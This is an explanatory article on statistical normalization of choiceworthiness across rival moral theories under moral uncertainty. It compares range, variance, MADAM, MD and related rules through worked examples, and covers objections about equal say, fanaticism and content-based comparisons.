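# Statistical normalization of value across rival moral theories

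## Why rival moral theories need a common scale

Statistical normalization is a family of methods for putting rival moral theories on one scale of value, so that someone unsure which theory is true can weigh them against each other. Each method uses a statistic of a theory's values, such as the difference between the best and worst options, and rescales the values so that this statistic is the same for every theory. Economists discussed a rule of this kind for comparing different people's preferences before philosophers applied the idea to moral theories.

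The need for a common scale arises from moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about morality itself rather than about an act's consequences. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who has £20 and can either eat out or pay for four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice may know exactly what the money would do but not whether she ought to donate it, because she is unsure how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

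Someone unsure which moral theory is true could act on the one she thinks most likely, a policy called My Favourite Theory. Tarsney, Thomas and MacAskill (2024), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, give an example where this goes badly. Suppose someone is 49% confident that the animals of some species matter morally, and can do something that would benefit a human being very slightly but harm those animals massively. My Favourite Theory may well imply that this person should go ahead. That seems reckless, and the obvious fix is to consider how much is at stake as well as how likely each theory is.

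### Maximizing expected choiceworthiness

Counting both requires two kinds of number. A person's credence in a theory is their degree of belief in it, from 0 to 1. The choiceworthiness of an option is the strength of the reasons for choosing it, according to one theory. Write $C(T_i)$ for the credence in theory $T_i$ and $CW_i(A)$ for the choiceworthiness of option $A$ on that theory. The expected choiceworthiness of $A$ is then

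$$EC(A) = \sum_i C(T_i) \times CW_i(A)$$

and the rule of maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) is to pick the option with the highest total. This is the standard formula for decisions under ordinary uncertainty, with moral theories in the place of possible states of the world. Ted Lockhart, Jacob Ross, Andrew Sepielli, William MacAskill and Toby Ord have all defended some version of it.

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, describes a lottery winner who wants to give the money away. The winner has credence 0.4 in an impartial theory, on which giving to the charity Malaria Consortium is far better than giving to family. The winner has credence 0.6 in a theory of special obligations to relatives, on which giving to family is slightly better. The first four columns of the table give Makins's numbers, and the last two show the effect of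 multiplying all the family theory's values by 1,000.

| Option | Impartial theory (0.4) | Family theory (0.6) | Expected choiceworthiness | Family theory × 1,000 | New expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give to Malaria Consortium | 1,000 | 40 | 424 | 40,000 | 24,400 |
| Give to family | 10 | 60 | 40 | 60,000 | 36,004 |

With the original numbers, MEC favours the charity by a wide margin, even though the winner thinks the family theory is more likely. Multiplying the family theory's numbers by 1,000 makes MEC favour the family. But the family theory has not changed, because it still ranks the options in the same order and the ratios between the gaps are the same. Any multiplier above 33 would reverse the advice, since the charity leads by 0.4 × 990 = 396 on the impartial theory and trails by 0.6 × 20 = 12 on the family theory.

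The winner's moral beliefs don't determine whether to write 60 or 60,000. Makins calls this the Scale Problem and says advice that depends on an arbitrary choice of scale is "no recommendation at all".

### What an interval scale leaves open

The multiplication does not alter the family theory, because choiceworthiness, where it has numbers at all, is usually measured on an interval scale. On such a scale, the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, but ratios of differences are meaningful. In temperature, for example, the gap between 10°C and 30°C is twice the gap between 10°C and 20°C, and this remains true in Fahrenheit. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, since the same two temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit. If the function $CW$ represents a theory, then so does $k \cdot CW + c$, for any positive $k$ and any $c$.

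The numbers typically come from how a theory ranks risky prospects. Suppose that, on some theory, $A$ is better than $B$, $B$ is better than $C$, and getting $B$ for certain is exactly as good as a fifty-fifty gamble between $A$ and $C$. Then $A$ is as far above $B$ as $B$ is above $C$. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a ranking of all such gambles obeys a few consistency axioms, comparisons like this one can be used to build an interval scale. But these comparisons are all made within a single theory, so they give no information about the size of that theory's unit relative to another theory's.

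Of the two arbitrary constants, only $k$ makes trouble for MEC. If the lottery winner adds 500 to every number of the family theory, both options gain 0.6 × 500 = 300 and their order stays as it was. More generally,

$$EC(A) - EC(B) = \sum_i C(T_i)\,[CW_i(A) - CW_i(B)]$$

and $c$ cancels inside each bracket. MEC therefore needs a way to compare differences across theories: is the gap between lying and telling the truth on this theory larger than the gap between them on that one? It has no need to compare levels, as in the question of whether telling the truth is better according to Kantianism than according to utilitarianism. A claim about how a difference on one theory compares in size with a difference on another is an intertheoretic comparison. Any solution comes down to choosing one positive multiplier for each theory, and since multiplying all the theories by the same number changes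 nothing, two theories need just one exchange rate between them.

Some moral views have no interval scale. Makins's example is the Ten Commandments, which list requirements and prohibitions without measuring how much worse it is to break one than another. Such a view has nothing to rescale, and MacAskill and colleagues use a separate voting rule for views that only rank options. Statistical normalization is for theories that have an interval scale but share no unit.

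### Average and total utilitarianism

A natural way to look for the exchange rate between two theories is to find a case on which they agree and equate their values there. Average and total utilitarianism look like promising candidates because they can share the same account of wellbeing and differ only in how they aggregate it. According to total utilitarianism, one should maximize the sum of everyone's wellbeing; according to average utilitarianism, one should maximize that sum divided by the number of people. The theories disagree about a policy that quadruples the population and halves average wellbeing. Total wellbeing doubles, so it is wrong to reject the policy on the total view, but wrong to adopt it on the average view. This leaves open which wrong is greater.

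One way to compare total and average utilitarianism is to assume that they agree about how much a person's wellbeing matters in a world with only that person, where total and average wellbeing are the same quantity. One unit of average wellbeing then counts the same as one unit of total wellbeing. Brian Hedden (2016), whom MacAskill and colleagues quote, applied this rate to a policy that raises the population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halves average wellbeing. If the average begins at $h$, the gain on the total view is $6{,}000{,}000{,}000h$ and the loss on the average view is $h/2$. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) therefore recommends the policy unless the agent is more than 99.9999999916% confident in average utilitarianism.

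Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons*, compare this with the opposite choice, in which the theories agree about a world of $10^{100}$ people. Giving everyone in that world one more unit of wellbeing raises the average by 1 and the total by $10^{100}$, so a unit of average wellbeing now counts for as much as $10^{100}$ units of total wellbeing. In Hedden's case, the loss of $h/2$ becomes so large that MEC rejects the policy unless credence in average utilitarianism is below roughly one in $10^{90}$. Total utilitarianism decides almost every real choice that affects population size if the theories are matched at the one-person world, and average utilitarianism does if they are matched at the enormous one, more or less regardless of which theory the agent believes.

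There is a continuum between the two. If the theories are scaled to match for a world of $N$ people, a unit of average wellbeing is worth $N$ units of total wellbeing. An agent with equal credence in each theory will then adopt Hedden's policy when $N$ is under 12 billion and reject it when $N$ is over 12 billion. Setting $N$ to the existing 6 billion looks moderate, but neither theory singles out that value of $N$. On that scale, the agent needs credence above two thirds in average utilitarianism to reject the policy.

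Hedden also objects that no choice of scale will help, because for a given fall in average welfare, average utilitarianism will dominate when the population increase is small and total utilitarianism will dominate when it is large. This objection is less damaging than it sounds, because a larger increase is a larger gain on the total view, and MEC is meant to respond to stakes. Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord, who examined these population cases at length in 2017, are inclined to accept that one theory dominates rather than treat it as a refutation. The arbitrariness of $N$ is a more serious problem.

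Sometimes an apparent point of agreement between two theories does not fix a single exchange rate between their scales. MacAskill and colleagues compare utilitarianism with prioritarianism, on which a gain in wellbeing matters more when it goes to someone worse off. Suppose a drug would give nine more years of life to each of two people, Annie and Betty, who are otherwise alike. Both theories imply that saving both is exactly twice as good as saving one, so one might assume that saving one has the same value on each theory. Suppose also that prioritarian value is the square root of years lived. If the women are 16, saving one is worth $\sqrt{25} - \sqrt{16} = 1$ on the prioritarian scale and 9 on the utilitarian scale. If they are 64, saving one is worth $\sqrt{73} - \sqrt{64}$, or about 0.54, on the prioritarian scale and still 9 on the utilitarian scale. The exchange rate nearly doubles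 if one sets it using the 64-year-olds instead of the 16-year-olds.

### The same problem between persons

Economists met this problem first. A person's utility function represents that person's preferences numerically. It is built from choices among gambles, as described above, and its unit is also arbitrary. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that utility functions alone therefore give no meaning to the claim that Alice prefers coffee to tea twice as strongly as Bob prefers beer to vodka. Yet people make such comparisons all the time, and anyone who wants to add up preference satisfaction across a society has to make them. Comparing theories poses the same formal problem as comparing people's preferences, so one set of rescaling rules can serve for both.

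Value may be harder to compare across moral theories than across people. Carr, in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, imagines one theory on which only happiness has value and another on which only the cultivation of virtue does. Neither theory provides a rate for trading happiness against virtue. Carr observes that if the two scales are unrelated, they cannot be averaged, just as 9 inches cannot be averaged with 14 degrees Celsius.

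James Hudson (1989), Edward Gracely (1996), and Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman (2014) hold that intertheoretic comparisons are never possible, and John Broome (2010, 2012) holds that they almost never are. Broome argues that total utilitarianism measures value in wellbeing and average utilitarianism in wellbeing per person, so averaging the two is like averaging a distance and a speed. The sceptics consider this lack of comparability a strong reason to reject maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC). Gracely, and Gustafsson with Torpman, instead adopted My Favourite Theory, which needs no common scale. Gustafsson gave up that view in 2022 for a different reason. Over a series of choices, it can recommend a sequence that is worse in expectation than some available alternative according to every theory in which the agent has any credence.

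The sceptics' hard cases, such as prioritarianism, show at most that some pairs of theories resist comparison. The argument from arbitrary units is more general, but MacAskill and colleagues reply that it would also rule out comparisons between moral views that people make easily. For example, someone can say that Laura used to think stealing from big corporations was only mildly wrong and now thinks it outrageous. Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, argues that whole classes of theories have enough principles in common to support comparisons. The sceptics are right that a theory's ranking of options does not fix its multiplier, but it does not follow that nothing else could.

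### What a normalization may claim to do

A rule that equalizes some statistic across theories gives each theory a multiplier, but it is less clear what the multiplier means. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three claims someone might make for it, using the example of a rule that gives every person the same distance between best and worst outcome. An economist could hold that the distances really are equal. The economist could instead accept that some people have far more at stake than others, but equalize anyway so that a "utility monster" with extremely strong preferences does not dictate every social decision. Or the economist could deny that there is any fact about whose preferences are stronger, and use the rule to reach a fair settlement, much as an election might let every voter score the candidates from 0 to 10.

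A normalization of moral theories may be meant to describe how the theories truly compare. It may instead be meant to prescribe how to weigh them regardless of the true comparison, perhaps because the true one would leave most decisions to whichever theory has the highest stakes. Or it may be meant as a substitute scale for theories that have no true comparison. It is unclear whether Lockhart, who proposed equalizing the range, meant his rule as a description or a substitute. MacAskill and colleagues read it as a substitute. They defend variance normalization as a substitute too, and argue that no such rule succeeds as a description.

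An objection to one claim about a normalization rule may not apply to another. If two theories have an obvious comparison and the rule gets it wrong, that is a counterexample to the claim that the rule reports how theories actually compare. It is not a counterexample to the rule as a substitute, which applies only where no comparison exists. Those who defend the rule as a prescription can accept the counterexample, but they need a reason for departing from the true comparison. A rule's multipliers might also shift as the agent learns more about which options will come up. That is hard to square with a report, since the relation between two moral theories should not depend on what the agent has recently learned, but a method for settling disputes might tolerate some movement. The complaint that fairness is owed to people and not to theories counts heavily against the report, and much less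 against a substitute that has to favour some theory if it is not even-handed. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues take no stand on which of the three claims is correct, and they disagree among themselves about whether giving theories equal influence has any bearing on how the theories actually compare.

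## Six statistical rules for setting the scale

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues compare six ways of choosing the multipliers, three from earlier writers and three new. Each divides a theory's values over some set of options by a statistic that measures how far apart those values are. After doing this for every theory, one can apply MEC to the rescaled values.

MacAskill and colleagues illustrate range normalization with an agent who has equal credence in two theories. Options A, B and C have the values 10, 9 and 0 on the first theory, and 0, 90 and 100 on the second. If these values are used as they stand, C wins with an expected choiceworthiness of 50, against 49.5 for B and 5 for A. But the second theory's larger numbers reflect only the choice of unit. Range normalization divides the first theory's values by 10 and the second's by 100. B then wins with 0.9, against 0.5 each for A and C,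 because it is nearly the best option on both theories, while A and C are each the worst option on one of them.

Dividing gets rid of the arbitrary unit because the statistic contains the same unit. Suppose someone writes a theory's values as $kv + c$ instead of $v$. A statistic $s$ is suitable if $s(kv + c) = k\,s(v)$, since then

$$\frac{kv + c}{s(kv + c)} = \frac{v}{s(v)} + \frac{c}{k\,s(v)}$$

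and the last term is the same for every option, so it can't affect which option MEC picks. The variance itself fails this test, because multiplying the values by $k$ multiplies their variance by $k^2$. Variance normalization therefore divides by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance.

Adding a constant to a theory's values makes no difference to MEC, so the theories do not need to have the same mean. If one subtracts each theory's mean anyway before dividing by its standard deviation, the results are z-scores, which statisticians use to compare quantities that have no common unit.

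The procedure cannot be applied to a theory on which all the options are equally good, because every measure of spread is then zero. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave such a theory's values unchanged, which is harmless because the theory adds the same amount to every option's total. But there is no intermediate treatment for theories on which the options are almost equally good. Values of 0.001 and 0 represent the same theory as values of 1,000 and 0, so without a shared unit it makes no sense to call a theory's differences small overall.

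### Range, mean-min and max-mean

Economists call range normalization the zero-one rule because it gives each person's best outcome the value 1 and worst outcome the value 0. Ted Lockhart applied the idea to moral theories in *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000), calling it the "Principle of Equity among Moral Theories". The principle treats the competing theories' best available acts in a situation as equally right, and their worst available acts as equally right too.

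Economists have offered several arguments for relative utilitarianism, the rule that makes social decisions by adding up people's zero-one utilities. Dhillon and Mertens (1999) showed in *Relative Utilitarianism* that it is the only rule satisfying a set of axioms about preferences over gambles. These axioms are weakened versions of Kenneth Arrow's conditions, which are each reasonable, but Arrow had proved that no method of combining people's rankings meets them all.

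*Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (Karni and Weymark 2024) starts instead from a theorem by John Harsanyi. The theorem assumes that each person's preferences over gambles and society's preferences all obey the axioms of expected utility, and that society prefers whatever some people prefer and nobody opposes. It follows that social value is a weighted sum of individual utilities, but the theorem does not determine the weights. Karni and Weymark add an impartiality axiom, which requires society to be indifferent between two gambles when two people have opposite and equally strong preferences between them and everyone else is indifferent.

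This gives everyone the same weight, but only because Karni and Weymark start by measuring strength of preference on the zero-one scale. They call this choice a normative judgment and accept that it treats people as equally capable of wellbeing even if they are not. So their theorem supports equal weights on zero-one utilities but is not an independent argument for equalizing the range. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) instead derives the equal ranges, by showing that expected utilities that meet its definition of comparability have ranges of the same length. Adding these utilities also gives relative utilitarianism.

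Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that the zero-one rule is the only way to compare the strength of different people's preferences. Weintraub rejects his arguments in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider the claim clearly false because there are other rules. Their objection seems a little hasty, since Hausman could accept that other formulas exist and still ask why their output should count as a comparison of preferences.

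Mean-min and max-mean normalization both began as objections to the zero-one rule. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Amartya Sen doubted that the rule was especially fair, since other systems have a similar symmetry. One such system gives everyone's worst alternative the value 0 and makes the values of all the alternatives sum to 1. With $n$ alternatives, that sum is $n$ times the distance from the minimum to the mean, so the system is equivalent to mean-min normalization, which equalizes that distance, provided everyone's utilities cover the same number of alternatives.

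Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, made the same kind of complaint against Lockhart. He asked why, if the aim is to equalize something, it shouldn't be the distance between the mean and the maximum. Both Sen and Sepielli wanted to show that the choice of the range was arbitrary, not to recommend an alternative.

### Variance, MADAM and MD

Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues introduced the other three rules, all of which use the value of every option. Variance normalization developed from an unpublished manuscript by Cotton-Barratt. It uses the average squared distance of the options' values from their mean. MADAM normalization uses the average distance from the median, and MD normalization uses the average distance between the values of two options drawn at random.

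In these rules, $v(x)$ is the value of option $x$ on a theory, $\mu$ is the mean value and $m$ is the median. The averages also need a measure over options, which gives each option a weight $q(x)$, with the weights summing to 1. If all $n$ options count equally, each weight is $1/n$.

| Rule | Divide the theory's values by | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Range | $\max v - \min v$ | Zero-one rule in economics; Lockhart for moral theories |
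| Mean-min | $\mu - \min v$ | Sen, as an objection |
| Max-mean | $\max v - \mu$ | Sepielli, as an objection |
| Variance | $\sqrt{\sum_x q(x)\,(v(x) - \mu)^2}$ | Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord |
| MADAM | $\sum_x q(x)\,\lvert v(x) - m\rvert$ | Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord |
| MD | $\sum_{x,y} q(x)\,q(y)\,\lvert v(x) - v(y)\rvert$ | Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord |

Variance is half the average *squared* difference between two randomly drawn options. It therefore uses the same pairs as MD but squares the gaps, which gives more weight to large ones.

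The MD formula compares each option with itself as well as with every other option. If there are $n$ equally weighted options, leaving out the self-comparisons multiplies the statistic by the same factor, $n/(n-1)$, for every theory, so it doesn't affect MEC. With an even number of equally weighted options, any point between the two middle values gives the same average distance, so MADAM doesn't depend on which one is used as the median.

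### All six rules on one decision

Suppose an agent must choose among six options and has credence 0.45 in theory 1 and 0.55 in theory 2. The theories assign these values:

| | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Theory 2 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 10 |

Only c and f can win. Options a and b are no better than c on theory 1 and worse on theory 2, and the same is true of d and e compared with f. The decision is therefore between c, which is better by 1 on theory 1, and f, which is better by 5 on theory 2.

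Theory 1 has a range of 1 and a mean of 0.5. Every option lies 0.5 from that mean, so the standard deviation and the average distance from the median are both 0.5. For MD, half of all ordered pairs combine a 1 with a 0, so the average difference is 0.5.

Theory 2 has a range of 10 and a mean of 5. The squared distances from the mean are 25, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 25, which average 8.67, so the standard deviation is about 2.94. The median is also 5, and the distances from it average 12/6 = 2. For MD, the differences within the 15 pairs of distinct options sum to 56. Each pair appears in both orders among the 36 ordered pairs, so the average is 112/36, or about 3.11.

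Dividing theory 2's statistic by theory 1's gives an exchange rate $r$, the number of theory 2's original units that count for as much as one unit of theory 1. If $p$ is the credence in theory 2, then f beats c when $5p > (1-p)\,r$, or

$$p > \frac{r}{r + 5}$$

| Rule | Statistic, theory 1 | Statistic, theory 2 | Exchange rate $r$ | Total for c | Total for f | f wins if credence in theory 2 exceeds |
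|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.725 | 0.550 | 0.667 |
| Max-mean | 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 1.450 | 1.100 | 0.667 |
| Mean-min | 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 1.450 | 1.100 | 0.667 |
| MD | 0.5 | 3.11 | 6.22 | 1.784 | 1.768 | 0.554 |
| Variance | 0.5 | 2.94 | 5.89 | 1.834 | 1.868 | 0.541 |
| MADAM | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 2.275 | 2.750 | 0.444 |

The totals are the expected choiceworthiness of c and f after normalization, calculated with the original credences. Totals can be compared within a row but not between rows, because each rule uses its own unit.

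An agent with credence 0.55 in theory 1 chooses c under range, max-mean, mean-min and MD, and f under variance and MADAM. MD and variance have very similar thresholds, 0.541 and 0.554, and disagree here only because 0.55 falls between them. Range and MADAM are much further apart. Under range, the agent would choose f only if their credence in theory 1 fell below a third.

The differences come from theory 2, which gives four options values between 4 and 6 and places the other two, a and f, far out on either side. The range depends only on a and f, so range normalization shrinks theory 2 the most. MADAM averages over all six options, so it shrinks theory 2 the least. Variance also averages over all six, but squaring gives a and f more influence. On theory 1, every option is equally far from the centre, so squaring makes no difference.

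Max-mean and mean-min agree with range only because each theory's mean lies halfway between its extremes. If f had the value 16 on theory 2 instead of 10, that theory's mean would rise to 6, which is 10 below the maximum and 6 above the minimum. The credence needed for f would become 0.59 under range, 0.65 under max-mean and 0.52 under mean-min. At the original credences, f would now rank first under mean-min, while c would still rank first under the other two.

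### Normalization as willingness to pay

Stuart Armstrong, who worked on these rules with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, suggests a way to interpret most of them. In *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* (2019), he imagines someone who can give up some utility to replace one outcome with another. Normalization sets the scale by treating the most that each person would give up as equal.

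Range normalization is based on how much you would pay to take control of your decisions from a nemesis who wants the outcome you consider worst. Max-mean is based on how much you would pay to take control from a process that chooses at random, and mean-min on how much you would pay to have that random process replace the nemesis. For MD, two outcomes are drawn at random, and the unit is the average amount you would pay to move from the worse to the better.

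In the six-option example, someone who believed theory 1 would accept a loss of up to 1 unit outside the decision to take over from the nemesis, and someone who believed theory 2 would accept a loss of up to 10, each measured by their own theory. Range normalization treats these two maximum losses as equal.

MADAM fits the same pattern, although Armstrong doesn't discuss it. It is the average amount someone would pay to get the better instead of the worse of two options, the median option and one drawn at random. Variance doesn't fit, as Armstrong notes, because it depends on squared utilities, so it would correspond to an average of squared payments rather than actual payments.

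Karni and Weymark interpret zero-one utilities in a similar way, using probability. Your utility for a gamble is the probability at which a chance of your best outcome, with your worst outcome otherwise, would be as good to you as the gamble. If that probability is 0.7 for one gamble and 0.5 for another, you would give up 0.2 of probability of your best outcome to have the first gamble instead of the second. Everyone's preferences are now measured in probability, but an extra 0.1 probability of the best outcome may matter far more to one person than to another. Looking at what people would give up makes it clearer what each rule equalizes, but doesn't give a reason to equalize it.

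A reader commenting on Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggested giving one dollar the same value on every theory. That would avoid relying on remote best and worst cases. But the reader noted that the results could be pathological for theories on which money hardly matters, because dividing by a dollar's tiny value makes everything else on the theory enormous. To fix this, the reader suggested using a small share of everything the agent owns instead of money alone.

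### Armstrong's case for max-mean

Armstrong applies the rules to policies, which are complete plans for what an agent will do in every situation. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, he says max-mean appeals to him most. The mean is the value a theory's adherent can expect from a randomly chosen policy, and the maximum is the value they can expect from the best one. Moving from a random policy to the best one is, in a sense, the whole job of an agent with a single set of values. The minimum, which is the value of the worst possible policy, has no such role, and Armstrong doesn't see why it should help set the scale.

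The value of information also helps explain the appeal of max-mean. Someone who knew nothing about their own values could do no better than choose at random, so the most they should give up to find out what they value is the distance from the mean to the maximum.

By September 2019, however, Armstrong had doubts about the random policy. *Best utility normalisation method to date?* points out that "random" could mean producing random outputs or picking randomly among outcomes, which can give different averages. A more basic problem is that the random policy includes options no theory under consideration would recommend. In the six-option example, a, b, d and e can't win, but they affect the mean. If only c and f were available, max-mean would switch from c to f. Every other rule would also choose f, because with two options each statistic depends only on the gap between them.

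Armstrong instead uses the random dictator policy, which picks a theory at random, with chances equal to the agent's credences, and then follows that theory's best policy. He divides each theory's values by the difference between the values it assigns to its own best policy and to the random dictator policy. This scale still allows compromise. Suppose several equally likely theories each assign 1 to a different top option, 1/2 to a shared second choice, and 0 to everything else. With more than two theories, the shared second choice has the highest normalized total and wins, even though the random dictator policy would never pick it.

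The distance between a theory's best option and the random dictator depends on the other theories and on the credences, as well as on the theory's own values. Armstrong saw that dividing by this distance can count credence twice. Suppose two theories have credences 0.6 and 0.4, and each gives its own favourite option the value 1 and the other's favourite 0. The random dictator is worth 0.6 on the likelier theory, which is 0.4 short of its best, and 0.4 on the other, which is 0.6 short. Dividing each theory's credence by its distance gives weights of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and 0.4/0.6 = 0.67. The likelier theory therefore has 2.25 times the weight of its rival, although it is only 1.5 times as likely.

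The final choice can also depend on how a dictator breaks ties. In the six-option example, a, b and c are equally good on theory 1, so a dictator following that theory could pick any of them. If the dictator would pick a, the random dictator is worth 5.5 on theory 2, and c has the highest normalized total. If the dictator would pick c, the random dictator is worth 7.75 on theory 2, and f has the highest normalized total.

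## Whether moral theories should have an equal say

The six rules can give opposite advice on the same decision, and Sen and Sepielli both doubted that there was a principled way to choose among them. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose a standard, the principle of equal say, which holds that if an agent has equal credence in two theories, the theories should have equal influence on the agent's decisions. MacAskill and colleagues add that a theory's influence over a wide variety of decisions should depend only on the agent's credence in it. The principle is vague without a definition of influence, and its proponents offer two formal ones, the first based on a theory's distance from complete indifference and the second on its voting power.

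The motive for giving moral theories an equal say is neutrality about which theory is correct. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues explain that if an agent is very confident in a theory, whether utilitarian, contractualist or a form of virtue ethics, a good method should not generally recommend acts that are very bad according to that theory. Lockhart defended range normalization on similar grounds, comparing it to an election in which every qualified voter's vote counts the same, however strongly the voters feel.

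This kind of neutrality requires less than equal say. A rule that let one theory count for up to a hundred times as much as another could still keep a theory that the agent is 99.9999% sure of from being overruled, but it could also give two equally credible theories very unequal influence. So someone could want this neutrality without accepting the principle that equally credible theories should have equal say.

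### Fanaticism

The most striking case for equal say involves an agent who is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism. The remaining 0.0001% of credence goes to a near-absolutist view, on which one must not lie unless the lie does as much good as saving $10^{100}$ lives. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say that the natural way to compare these views is to suppose that they agree about the value of saving a life. The near-absolutist view then just adds an enormous reason against lying. If a lie would save $N$ lives, the difference in expected choiceworthiness between lying and not lying, measured in lives, is

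$$0.999999\,N + 0.000001\,(N - 10^{100}) = N - 10^{94}$$

The agent should therefore refuse to lie even to save billions of people. Cutting the credence by another factor of a billion makes no practical difference, because the threshold is still $10^{85}$ lives. This is fanaticism, in which a theory with tiny credence determines the decision because the stakes are enormous if it is true. Under a rule that gave theories equal say, a theory with a millionth of the agent's credence would have only about a millionth of the influence.

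But the arithmetic is the same in a purely factual version of the case. Suppose the agent is certain of utilitarianism and has 0.0001% credence that a particular lie would cause $10^{100}$ deaths. MEC again forbids the lie unless it saves more than $10^{94}$ lives, and normalization can't help because there is only one theory to rescale. Makins points out that under any rule that maximizes an expectation, an unlikely, high-stakes possibility will sometimes determine the choice. An agent who uses normalization to avoid fanaticism therefore treats a tiny credence in a moral claim differently from the same credence in a factual one.

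That is awkward for defenders of MEC, who usually argue that moral uncertainty deserves the same treatment as any other kind. A paper from the Happier Lives Institute, which studies wellbeing, rejects the analogy on the grounds that moral uncertainty differs from other kinds in several important respects, so a response that would be irrational for one kind might be rational for another. Someone who wants normalization to override a known comparison needs an argument like that.

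### Fairness to theories

Sepielli objects that fairness is owed to people, not theories. One might call an agent unfair to Kantianism for giving it less credence than the evidence supports, but an agent who gives it the right credence wrongs nobody if other theories still outweigh it. Lockhart compares theories to voters in an election, but theories, unlike voters, have no claim to be heard. If little is at stake according to a theory, an accurate representation of it should show that.

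In a case from Tarsney, Simone divides her credence between utilitarianism and a sufficientarian theory, on which the interests of people below some threshold of wellbeing count twice as much as those of people above it. This ratio doesn't determine whether the sufficientarian theory gives the badly off more weight than utilitarianism does, or the well off less. But the theory plausibly gives the badly off at least as much weight, and the well off no more. If so, the badly off count for between one and two times as much as they do on utilitarianism. Tarsney calls this rough comparability.

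Suppose Simone has equal credence in the two theories and is choosing among taxes of various sizes, each of which takes 1.1 units of wellbeing from the well off for every unit it gives to the badly off. Utilitarianism implies a loss of 0.1 per unit given. The sufficientarian theory implies a gain of 2 − 1.1 = 0.9 if the theories agree about the well off, or 1 − 0.55 = 0.45 if they agree about the badly off. Either way, MEC clearly favours the tax. Range and variance normalization, applied to these taxes alone, both make the loss as large as the gain and leave Simone indifferent. They would distort the comparison less if applied to a wider set of decisions, but the result could still fall outside Tarsney's bounds.

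This is a serious problem if normalization is meant to describe how theories really compare. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether equal say bears on the true comparison, but they think equal say clearly matters if normalization is a prescription or a substitute.

The case for giving moral theories an equal say is weaker than its proponents suggest. They compare it to limiting the influence of a utility monster, but that limit protects other people who would otherwise lose out. No one loses out in this way when one moral theory outweighs another. The reason for limiting a theory's influence must instead be that the agent should not have to live by a view she almost entirely rejects. That would justify capping the influence of very unlikely theories, but not erasing a moderate difference in stakes between two theories that Simone finds equally credible.

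The objection is much weaker against normalization as a substitute for missing comparisons between theories. If there is no fact about how the stakes on two theories compare, equalizing them doesn't misrepresent anything. MacAskill and colleagues defend equal say only for this situation. They argue that the agent still needs some scale, and that an unequal one, such as a scale on which average and total utilitarianism agree about the one-person world, is partisan.

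My Favourite Theory can be applied without any scale for comparing theories, but it would rule out a compromise that is almost the best option on every theory. The case for using statistical normalization where theories lack a comparison is therefore fairly good, and the main question is how many pairs of theories really lack one.

### Comparisons from shared content

Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, argues that the content of the theories should determine how an agent compares them, including the claims that underlie their value assignments. Tarsney calls this content-based aggregation. His later article describes Clara, who is certain that consequentialism is true and that pleasure has value, but is unsure whether beauty matters too. She has credence $p$ in a theory on which only pleasure counts, and $1 - p$ in one on which both count. Let a hedon be a unit of pleasure,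 and let an aestheton be the amount of beauty that is worth one hedon on the theory that values both. Tarsney proposes that the expected value of an option $O$ is

$$EV(O) = \text{hedons}(O) + (1 - p)\,\text{aesthetons}(O)$$

If $p$ is 0.5, a hedon is worth two aesthetons in expectation.

Normalization gives a different answer. With four equally weighted options that combine 0 or 10 hedons with 0 or 10 aesthetons, the theory that values both goods has twice the range of the hedonist theory and about 1.41 times the standard deviation. A hedon is then worth three aesthetons under range normalization and about 2.4 under variance normalization. Clara has no doubts about the value of pleasure, but both rules make a hedon count for less on one theory simply because that theory also values beauty. This is good evidence that normalization should not replace a comparison based on shared content.

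A third theory can sometimes connect two that have no good in common. Suppose only pleasure has value on one theory and only knowledge on another. If the agent also has some credence in a pluralist theory on which both matter, Tarsney uses that theory's exchange rate between pleasure and knowledge to compare the other two. If the agent has credence in several pluralist theories, this works only if their rates are consistent.

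James Hudson, a sceptic about intertheoretic comparisons, gave an example that tests this method. An agent has credence 0.6 that only pleasure is good and 0.4 that only self-realization is. One act yields 10 hedons and 2 "reals" (Hudson's unit of self-realization), and the other yields 9 hedons and 30 reals. The agent is certain that one of the two goods is worthless, so she has no pluralist theory to connect them. Suppose she now moves a thousandth of her credence to a pluralist theory. If a real is worth one hedon on that theory, the second act wins easily, since 0.4 × 28 = 11.2 exceeds 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 (ignoring the small shift in credence). If a real is worth a hundredth of a hedon, the first act wins. A theory that the agent almost certainly rejects therefore determines which act wins, even though the stakes on that theory aren't enormous. Tarsney's reply to the general worry is that the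 agent's credence in the pluralist theories, together with principles of rationality, is enough to ground the comparison even if those theories are false.

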